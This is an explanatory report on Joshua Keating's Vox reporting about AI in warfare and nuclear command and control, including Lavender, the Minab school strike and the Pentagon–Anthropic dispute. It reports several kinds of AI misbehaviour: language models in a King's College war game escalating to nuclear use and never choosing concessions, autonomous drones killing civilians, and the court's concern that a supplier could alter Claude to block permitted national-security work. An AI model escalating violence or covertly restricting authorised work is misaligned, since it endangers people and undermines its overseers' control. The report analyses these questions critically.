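# Joshua Keating's Vox reporting on AI, warfare and geopolitics

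## Who Joshua Keating is and what he has written about AI and war

Joshua Keating is an American journalist who covers foreign policy and the future of international conflict for the US news site Vox. Since 2025 his reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) has focused mainly on its use around nuclear weapons. He worries about how people will decide whether to launch once AI systems supply much of their information and set much of the pace. He thinks the scenario familiar from films, in which a computer seizes the missiles and fires them, is mostly the wrong thing to fear. The former nuclear commanders he interviewed all want a person to make the launch decision. Keating explains this view and the reporting behind it at length in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a podcast interview for the national-security site Lawfare.

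### Career

Keating covered foreign affairs before he wrote about AI. He is from New York City and graduated from Oberlin College in Ohio. He wrote and edited for six years at *Foreign Policy*, a magazine on international affairs, and later became a senior editor at the online magazine *Slate*. According to Editor & Publisher's *Joshua Keating joins Vox as senior correspondent*, he created "If It Happened There" at *Slate*, a satirical series that covered American news as a correspondent from abroad might.

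In August 2021 Keating left Slate to become global security reporter at a new Washington publication, which soon launched as Grid (Ahmed 2021, *Slate editor Keating to join new D.C. publication as global security reporter*). He then covered global security for The Messenger, another news start-up. Vox hired him from there as a senior correspondent in November 2023, and he started on 4 December (Ahmed 2023, *Keating to join Vox as senior correspondent*). He has reported from countries including Russia, China, Iraq, Somalia and Haiti, according to the biography on Outrider's *Joshua Keating* page.

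His 2018 book *Invisible Countries: Journeys to the Edge of Nationhood* covers unrecognised countries, disputed territories, and how the world map changes or fails to change. AI is not among these subjects, but he also writes about how states treat one another in his later work, where AI mostly appears as something that governments acquire, fear in each other's hands and might use badly in a crisis.

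### The fellowship and the disclosures

On 27 August 2025 Vox (2025) announced that Keating had become a fellow of the Outrider Foundation, which supports media projects about nuclear threats and climate change. The foundation runs the fellowship with Journalism Funding Partners, a nonprofit that channels donations to newsrooms. The grant pays for a series of stories on nuclear weapons and AI over the following year. Keating would also work with Vox's daily podcast, *Today, Explained*, on an episode connected to one of the stories. Vox described the grant as funding his "continued reporting" on the subject, so he was already covering it.

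Outrider has a cause, and it describes its work with journalists as explaining "how smart policy can sustain a safe and livable planet" (Outrider, 2025). Keating closed the Lawfare interview by telling listeners that "it's the nuclear weapons you should be worried about more than the AI", a conclusion that a foundation concerned with nuclear threats would presumably welcome. That is not evidence that Outrider shaped his conclusion, and anyone can check his reasons against the people and studies he cites. Readers should still know who paid, and Vox tells them by naming both Outrider and Journalism Funding Partners in a credit line at the foot of articles such as *How to kill a rogue AI*.

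Vox also has ties to two of the AI companies covered in the series. Its parent, Vox Media, is one of several publishers with a partnership agreement with OpenAI. Keating disclosed this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article about OpenAI's work with a weapons laboratory, and said the reporting remains editorially independent. The article includes critics of the laboratory's electricity use, water use and hazardous waste, but no one quoted in it questions whether the model gives weapons scientists reliable answers, which seems an odd gap given the setting.

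The other tie is to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Vox has disclosed in its coverage of the company that one of Anthropic's early investors is James McClave, whose BEMC Foundation helps fund Future Perfect, Vox's section on large global problems and how to address them. The tie is relevant to Keating's series because one article is about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and others mention it.

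### The work on AI, in order

Keating's articles and interviews on AI and war since the fellowship began include the following.

- 7 November 2025: Vox's *How AI might actually start a nuclear war*, an interview with Noel King, co-host of *Today, Explained*, on the computing already inside the nuclear forces.
- 20 November 2025: *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, on AI in nuclear systems and why a machine that launches by itself is probably not the main danger for now.
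- 2 January 2026: *How to kill a rogue AI*, on a paper from the think tank RAND about last-resort responses to an AI system that its operators can no longer stop.
- 28 February 2026: *The nuclear nightmare at the heart of the Trump-Anthropic fight*, on the nuclear side of the quarrel between Anthropic and the US government.
- 2 April 2026: *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, on AI at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.
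- 4 June 2026: *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, on how a conventional war between nuclear powers could get out of hand once both sides rely on AI.
- 8 July 2026: the Lawfare interview, in which Keating looks back over the series.

Keating told Lawfare that over the months he reported on AI and war, the subject went from a theoretical, futuristic problem to one that felt very present. Between his first article and his last, US forces used Claude in a bombing campaign in Iran, and the Pentagon fell out with Claude's developer over the terms of such use. He said he had become less worried than when he started about AI taking control of nuclear weapons, and more worried about people using them with AI assisting in the process.

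### How he reports

Most of Keating's evidence comes from interviews with people who have held the relevant jobs. For the nuclear series, he spoke to several former heads of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He also interviewed Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms-control official under President Obama, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first leader of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI-aided targeting. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, he also quotes researchers including Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Rebecca Hersman, who once directed a Pentagon agency and now works at an AI policy think tank.

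Relying on retired officials has a drawback. They can usually talk more freely than serving ones, but they know the nuclear systems best as they were when they left, and much of what has happened since is secret. Their remarks are good evidence of how commanders think about AI, but weaker evidence of what AI does inside the American nuclear forces today, and presumably weaker still for China or Russia.

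Keating also reports first-hand. He took part in a war game run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University in the autumn of 2025 and toured Los Alamos in January 2026. Officials at Los Alamos did not let him question the model, so he relies on what its users told him about it. The war game's organisers had him agree not to name or directly quote the other players, so readers have only his account of how those players argued.

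Keating is willing to hear out people he might be expected to dismiss. One researcher he interviewed wants the United States to build something like the Soviet "dead hand", a system that could launch missiles automatically if an attack had incapacitated the leadership. The researcher argued that anyone who does not trust humans to design an AI good enough for this should not trust them with nuclear weapons either. Keating, who describes himself as the more sceptical of the two about nuclear weapons, told Lawfare that he agreed with this argument. But he takes it as a reason to doubt that people should have the weapons.

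Keating relies on others most for technical matters, and his explanations of them can be loose. In the Los Alamos article, he describes a model's "weights" as the parameters that AI systems use to process training data. Weights are the numbers that training produces, which the model then uses to respond to what a user types. Nothing else in the article depends on this description, but it suggests using the studies themselves, rather than Keating's summaries, for claims about how the models behave.

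### The terms he uses

Much of the series concerns where machines are used in a chain of events that starts with sensors detecting a possible threat and ends, in the worst case, with a weapon going off.

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In a missile attack, for example, sensors register the launch, officers assess it, and the president, who may have 30 minutes or less, decides whether to retaliate. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Arms Control Association, 2025) distinguishes the decision-making processes (NC2) from the wider set of systems, including communications (NC3). "AI in nuclear command and control" can therefore refer to very different things. Keating's mildest example is software that predicts when a valve will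 need repair, which few people would object to.

Keating uses "strategic warning" to mean combining satellite, radar and other sensor data to detect a threat as early as possible. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes both the benefits and the risks of using AI for this. A model can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than a person, which might give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. It might also report an attack that is not happening, as a Soviet warning system without modern AI did in September 1983, when it signalled that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. No machine fires weapons at this stage, but everyone later in the chain relies on the warning system's reports.

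Decision support is software that sorts information, identifies threats or recommends options, and leaves the choice to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and by Keating's account American forces have used it to pass dozens of possible Russian targets a day to the Ukrainians. The Ukrainians can then strike a target, check it or ignore it.

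Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on 6 July 2026, when Russia sent a group of drones against the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drones were beyond their operators' control and relied on AI to find fuel canisters, which someone had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three of them. Humans had chosen the kind of target and launched the drones, but after that no one had to approve the attack and no one could call it off.

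A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action, such as a strike, before a machine carries it out. In the Hoover game, players could set a ship-defence system to fire by itself or to wait for a commander's order. The same equipment can therefore be an autonomous weapon or not depending on the setting, which an outsider looking at the ship could not easily tell.

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers a wide range of human involvement. It applies both to an officer who studies drone footage for an hour before approving a strike and to one who has ten seconds and only a recommendation on a screen to go on. Keating doubts the standard assurance that a human will always decide because of cases like the second. He asked on Lawfare what having a human in the loop actually means "if the human is getting all their information from AI".

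## AI in conventional war and the dispute over autonomous weapons

The best-known reports of people approving a machine's recommendations within seconds concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza to pick out members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating writes that some reports suggest Lavender had an error rate of around 10 percent. In his Lawfare interview with Anderson and colleagues, he said "up to" 10 percent and added that such a rate could be catastrophic for the whole world in a nuclear setting.

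### What Lavender's 10 percent means

Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes a passage saying that the targeting system makes "what are regarded as 'errors' in approximately 10% of cases" and occasionally marks people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. The 10% figure comes from the Israeli magazine +972, whose reporters interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand knowledge of the targeting systems in 2024.

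The 10 percent is a share of the people Lavender marked. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, calls it a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. It can't mean that here, because Gaza had roughly a million adults, and wrongly flagging a tenth of them would produce about 100,000 names. The whole list had 37,000, according to the Guardian's reporting, cited in Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*.

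A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people were marked by mistake. That figure doesn't measure wrongful deaths, because Israeli forces did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and because it excludes people who died beside a correctly identified target, of whom there may have been many. +972 described a companion program, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked marked men so that the military could bomb them when they entered the family home. If such a strike killed a real militant and his children, the children's deaths would not count as a Lavender error. Lavender reportedly gave each Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, so the error rate would depend on how high a score the officers required.

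The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a digest of CNN's coverage, but it did not deny that Lavender exists. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. +972's sources said that the human review was often a "rubber stamp" and could take as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has still formally made the decision.

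Keating carefully attributes the 10 percent figure to reports, but his nuclear comparison doesn't really work. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so by this measure warning systems already have a 100 percent error rate. The danger there depends on how often false alarms occur and whether anyone checks them, which makes the 20-second review the more worrying precedent.

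### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, Iranian state media reported 182, and Keating's article gives a figure of at least 175.

Suspicion soon fell on AI because the US military was using the Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and, according to Air Force Times, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

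Keating told Lawfare that he was very interested in whether Claude or Maven had a part in the Minab strike. But he thought it mattered more that the military had apparently fed the system outdated information showing the school as a military target, and that this happened at a Pentagon with "a certain amount of contempt for rules of engagement" and for military lawyers. He was more concerned about how people use these products than about dangers intrinsic to them.

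The evidence for outdated information is strong. The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base, and a fence was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, as The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images. An American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site. An American system had therefore contained the correct information for more than six years when the missiles struck.

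His point about the rules of engagement is harder to establish. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given it some support by disparaging "stupid rules of engagement" and boasting that he gave the military "maximum authorities on the battlefield", as reported in The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*. But rules of engagement mostly govern what commanders may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept. If the officers thought they were hitting a naval building, stricter rules might have changed nothing unless they also required a new check of the site. Staff cuts are more directly linked to the strike. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review counted them among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's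 summary of that investigation, describes the office for protecting civilians as gutted.

Bloomberg's reporting also complicates the view of AI that Keating gave two months earlier. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had relied on sources who said the software was not to blame. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and the staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's headline goes too far, since AI was one cause among several. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and AI's exact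 role remains unresolved.

Keating may still be right that the bad data mattered most, but it is now harder to treat the data and the AI as separate explanations. Outdated records are a constant problem in targeting, and part of an analyst's job is to catch them. If officers relied on Maven for checks that analysts used to spend hours on, the software helps explain why nobody noticed that the naval building had become a school. The pace can't have helped either, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although planners had presumably prepared many of them before the war.

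US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures. It is also using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This might be sensible, because software that searched both databases could have found the analyst's note. It would also fit Keating's view that how a tool is used matters more than the tool itself. The command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the delay since then reflected failures going back years.

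### Drones in Ukraine

In Gaza and Minab, people approved the strikes, at least formally. Most of Keating's Ukrainian examples in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* also involve AI supporting human decisions. He mentions the targets that Americans pass on from Maven and a Ukrainian system nicknamed "Uber for artillery", which coordinates fire along the front. He claims more generally that Ukraine has used AI to compete on more equal terms with a much larger enemy. He is more concerned with what comes next, especially an American plan for swarms of cheap AI-enabled drones that would create a "hellscape" for a Chinese force invading Taiwan. The Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia showed that fighting in Ukraine has already gone beyond AI-coordinated artillery.

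### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over whether an AI company may forbid such uses became public in February 2026. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first major AI laboratory to agree to work on the US military's classified networks, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A $200 million Pentagon contract followed in July 2025. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* recounts that the Pentagon at first had to follow Anthropic's usage policy like any other customer.

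Anthropic later loosened its terms for national-security work but kept two "red lines", which prohibit the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither would have kept Claude out of the Iran campaign or prevented what happened at Minab, because Claude ranked targets for people to approve.

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic asked for guarantees on its two red lines and the Pentagon refused. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. The Pentagon's threats included cancelling the contract and using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The harshest threat was to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of other contractors' work for the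 Pentagon. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Two days later the bombing of Iran began, while Claude was still part of Maven.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

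The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and so far it has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work the contract allowed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

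On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases aren't many, and appeals courts seldom grant such petitions. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude in the meantime.

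### The question about the missile

Keating's article on the dispute, *The nuclear nightmare at the heart of the Trump-Anthropic fight*, came out on the day the bombing of Iran began. It is about a hypothetical question that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei before the dispute became public. Michael wanted to know whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them.

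The two sides give different accounts of Amodei's answer. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, and that Michael was outraged. A defense official's version of the reply, given to the Washington Post and repeated by Landymore at the technology site Futurism, was "You could call us and we'd work it out." People familiar with Anthropic's view told Semafor the company had made an offer on missile defense. Reports of the question also differ. Semafor describes a question about hypersonic missiles in an early December conversation, while the Post describes one about a nuclear-armed missile in a January meeting.

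Both sides may be describing the same conversation. If a man offered an exception for missile defense and suggested a phone call about anything it didn't cover, an irritated official could easily think he wanted a call in the middle of an attack. But the "call us" line comes from one party to a contract dispute, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a war.

Keating told Lawfare that letting AI help shoot down incoming missiles isn't the "slam dunk case" it might appear to be, because planning for missile defense can itself escalate a conflict. He didn't explain how, but the usual argument is that nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. If the United States could shoot down most of the Chinese missiles that would survive an American first strike, for example, China might see the defense system as preparation for an attack, even if Washington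 saw it as purely defensive. China might then build more missiles, or plan to fire them earlier in a crisis.

An exception for "missile defense" would also have to specify whether it covered AI used to fire interceptors, to judge whether an attack is real, or both. In the scenario Keating describes, commanders under missile attack also have to plan retaliation. Firing at a false target wastes an interceptor, but wrongly telling a president that the attack is real could start a nuclear war. The same sensors and software may well feed both decisions.

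### The case for "all lawful uses"

Michael's argument is strongest for missile interceptors. In podcast comments reported by the newspaper The Republic, he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space, against an incoming missile. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. These are good examples, because the US Navy has had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980, and few people worry about them. A ban on all autonomous weapons, read literally, would cover these guns too.

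The Pentagon was also worried about depending on one supplier. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that defense leaders were alarmed when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Keating's reporting gives this worry some support. He told Lawfare that Elon Musk had cut the Ukrainian military's access to the Starlink satellite network for fear of nuclear escalation, and that Musk's company SpaceX raised the price of broadband for American attack drones during the Iran war. Voters can't remove a supplier that switches off a weapon the way they can remove a government that misuses one.

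Anthropic replied by citing Amodei's earlier statement that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions" and that the company had never objected to particular operations. On this account, the red lines are ordinary contract terms that the Pentagon knew about when it signed. Amodei also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do, so a contract that only required uses to be "lawful" would permit too much. That requirement would also be a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the main American restriction on them has long been the Pentagon's own directive, which a secretary can rewrite.

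A government can reasonably refuse to buy on these terms, and the Pentagon had other sellers. According to Scientific American, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for its unclassified systems. The blacklisting is much harder to defend on the same grounds, because it also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. A well-founded fear that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude would justify it, but the appeals judges disagreed about whether the department had enough reason for that fear.

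### Why AI companies are different customers' suppliers

Keating sees the dispute as partly cultural, a point he takes from Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven. Shanahan told him that if the Pentagon asked Northrop Grumman or Lockheed for the Death Star, the planet-destroying station in *Star Wars*, the company would ask how big it should be. AI companies, however, have their own ideas about how customers should use their products. When Project Maven began, for example, some Google employees objected to building systems for the military. Keating thinks this changes the balance of power between the Pentagon and its suppliers, but told Lawfare he wasn't sure how it would turn out.

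The contrast fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry. Palantir, which now supplies Maven, also grew up in Silicon Valley and has made military work a large part of its business. Money probably explains some of the difference. Lockheed sells mostly to governments and can hardly afford to refuse its main customer, whereas a company that sells mostly to civilians can survive losing a $200 million contract. Its engineers can also leave for a rival that doesn't make weapons. If so, the Pentagon's leverage over AI companies will depend on how much of their income it comes to provide.

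### Rules for autonomous weapons

Keating has said more about where limits might come from than about what they should be. He told Lawfare that governments will have to negotiate with adversaries as well as allies to draw a line between software that predicts repairs and a machine in full control of nuclear weapons. He regards agreement on keeping a human in the loop, such as the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, as "low-hanging fruit" that might restart wider talks. He also mentions the warnings of UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a recent papal encyclical on AI that discusses autonomous weapons at length.

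The most precise standard in Keating's articles comes from Rebecca Hersman, the former Pentagon official now at GovAI. She told him that meaningful human control means, at a minimum, that a system "will not exceed the authority that it has been given". This standard would allow Michael's laser, provided it fired only at drones. It would also allow a weapon with very broad authority to kill, as long as it stayed within that authority, so a treaty would also need to limit how much authority people may delegate.

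Governments have discussed such a treaty at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. Guterres called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026, and the group of experts working on a text had a mandate to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks proceed by consensus, so any of the larger military powers, including the United States, can block a result. The Pentagon would not accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons from a supplier, so it seems unlikely to accept one from other governments.

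## How AI could lead to nuclear war with humans still in command

Governments find it easier to rule out machines that launch nuclear weapons than machines that launch drones. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control the nuclear decision, and Keating's former STRATCOM commanders want the same. Keating's central argument is that this consensus leaves most of the danger in place. It runs roughly as follows:

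1. No state is likely to let AI order a launch.
2. AI is entering the systems that warn of an attack and may help leaders choose a response.
3. A president may have 30 minutes or less to decide.
4. A person may therefore give the order, but in response to a threat that a machine identified and from options that a machine selected.

The claim about launch orders looks fairly safe for now. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a nuclear launch. A leader who won't share that power with his generals is unlikely to give it to software.

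There is stronger evidence that AI is entering nuclear warning systems than that it is entering decision support. Experts at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command and control, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes these as simpler forms of AI and says decision-support tools may follow. Keating's argument is therefore partly a forecast. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, welcomes much of this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Keating doubts that anyone can separate early warning from that decision so neatly.

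An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive, and detecting it and briefing the president use up some of that time. But this deadline only applies if the president has to respond before the missiles land, and American submarines could retaliate afterwards. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on such second-strike forces, because a state that trusts them has less reason to take risks with AI. Keating's argument is therefore stronger for a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal than for the United States, although it also keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning.

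Presidents have always chosen from options that somebody else prepared. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out more creative solutions. Officers can leave them out too, but a president can ask them why.

### False alarms

Keating draws his evidence that human doubt matters from the Cold War. In September 1983, light reflecting off clouds caused a false alarm in the Soviet missile warning system, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the alarm. According to Chatham House, he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested.

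In Keating's other case, a call in the middle of the night woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of a Soviet missile launch. Keating told Lawfare that Brzezinski waited a few minutes and decided not to wake Carter. He presents both cases as people sensing that something wasn't right. But Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and was about to phone Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. If Gates is right, those systems did more than Brzezinski's instincts to prevent a disaster.

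People can also wrongly reject correct information from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

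Keating accepts that detection has improved since the 1980s. Better detection should mean fewer false alarms, but people may also check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people wrongly trusted automation significantly more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose an old warning system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99 percent of them. On average, 0.1 false alarms get through. A new AI system produces only one in a decade, but officers have come to trust it and would catch a false alarm only 80 percent of the time. On average, 0.2 now get through, twice as many as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that Keating could be right even if AI warning systems turn out to be excellent.

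### Opaque models and missing data

Keating told Lawfare about three technical worries: opaque reasoning, a lack of data on nuclear war, and automation bias. Even the designers of a large language model can't always explain why it gave a particular answer. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center compares Petrov, who understood how his satellites worked and how they could fail, with an official who receives an AI system's estimate that a launch is 94 percent probable. The official can't reconstruct the system's reasoning, and so has difficulty knowing what to doubt.

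When an AI model warns of an attack, operators can partly compensate for its opacity by checking the warning against a different sensor, which doesn't require understanding the model. Opacity is harder to deal with when a model recommends a response, because no sensor can confirm that a recommendation is wise.

The lack of data is also a bigger problem for advice than for warning. Decades of missile tests and space launches show what a launch looks like. But only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, against an enemy that had none, so a model that advises on a nuclear exchange has to rely on exercises, theory and books. Keating wonders whether a model that has read Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling might treat a nuclear strike as a bargaining move, where a person would think of their family burning. Human advisers lack experience of nuclear war too, as Keating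 acknowledged when he told Vox that it has no real veterans, but they at least have something to lose.

### The King's College London war games

Keating cites a study from King's College London as evidence that language models are hawkish. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

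Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one model threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by randomly making some actions more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

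Keating quotes Payne's remark that the models treated nuclear weapons as "legitimate strategic options, not moral thresholds". Payne applies this especially to Claude and Gemini, and calls GPT-5.2 a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Keating leaves out the finding most relevant to his 30-minute problem, which is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference.

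The game's rules make the 95 percent figure less alarming. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was a sensible way to try to win. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by another researcher who uses language models to study nuclear strategy, argues that such abstract contests offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". The models also played leaders, whereas Keating worries mostly about their use as advisers.

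Keating told Lawfare that models are quicker than human players to recommend nuclear signalling or use. Payne's study can't show this, because it had no human players. But Payne describes an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis, and says the models were significantly more aggressive. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's war games, saw a disturbing pattern when she gave five off-the-shelf models the role of decision-makers. Keating adds that other researchers have prompted models to give less escalatory advice. These findings suggest that a model's advice in a crisis would depend heavily on which model it was and how someone had described the situation to it, which is a good reason not to rely on one even if models aren't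 inherently aggressive.

### Automation bias and the West Point cadets

Keating told Lawfare that West Point cadets who take a course on AI are less prone to automation bias than the public. For this research, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets in May 2025. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education and had done the same task. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken algorithm, and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026).

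Keating's description makes it sound as if a course produced the result, but the study didn't test the effect of a course. The researchers recruited the cadets through a compulsory class on international relations, and West Point teaches all its students something about AI. The difference might come from that teaching, from military training in general, or from the sort of person who goes to West Point. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training is the cause. The cadets also answered with no lives at stake, in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

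A more basic problem with taking comfort from the cadets is that the president decides whether to launch, and most presidents have had no such training. The public may be the better guide to that decision.

Evidence from actual wars is disputed. Sources told +972 that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, which, if true, might be automation bias at its worst. But Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected levels of confidence commanders had accepted.

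### Escalation at machine speed

Keating also describes how a conventional war could become nuclear without any AI in the nuclear forces. He uses a comparison from *Army of None*, by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes and regained it in less than an hour. Scharre fears a similar "flash war". If American and Chinese ships had AI systems that could fire at threats, each side's response would set off the other's, and a skirmish could become a battle before any commander understood why.

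The comparison with a market crash is imperfect. Stock exchanges can stop trading and cancel trades afterwards, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped end the fall, but no one has that power over two hostile navies. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and said there were no good answers. But ships and missiles are far slower than trades, and a person would still have to order a nuclear strike before a naval battle became a nuclear war.

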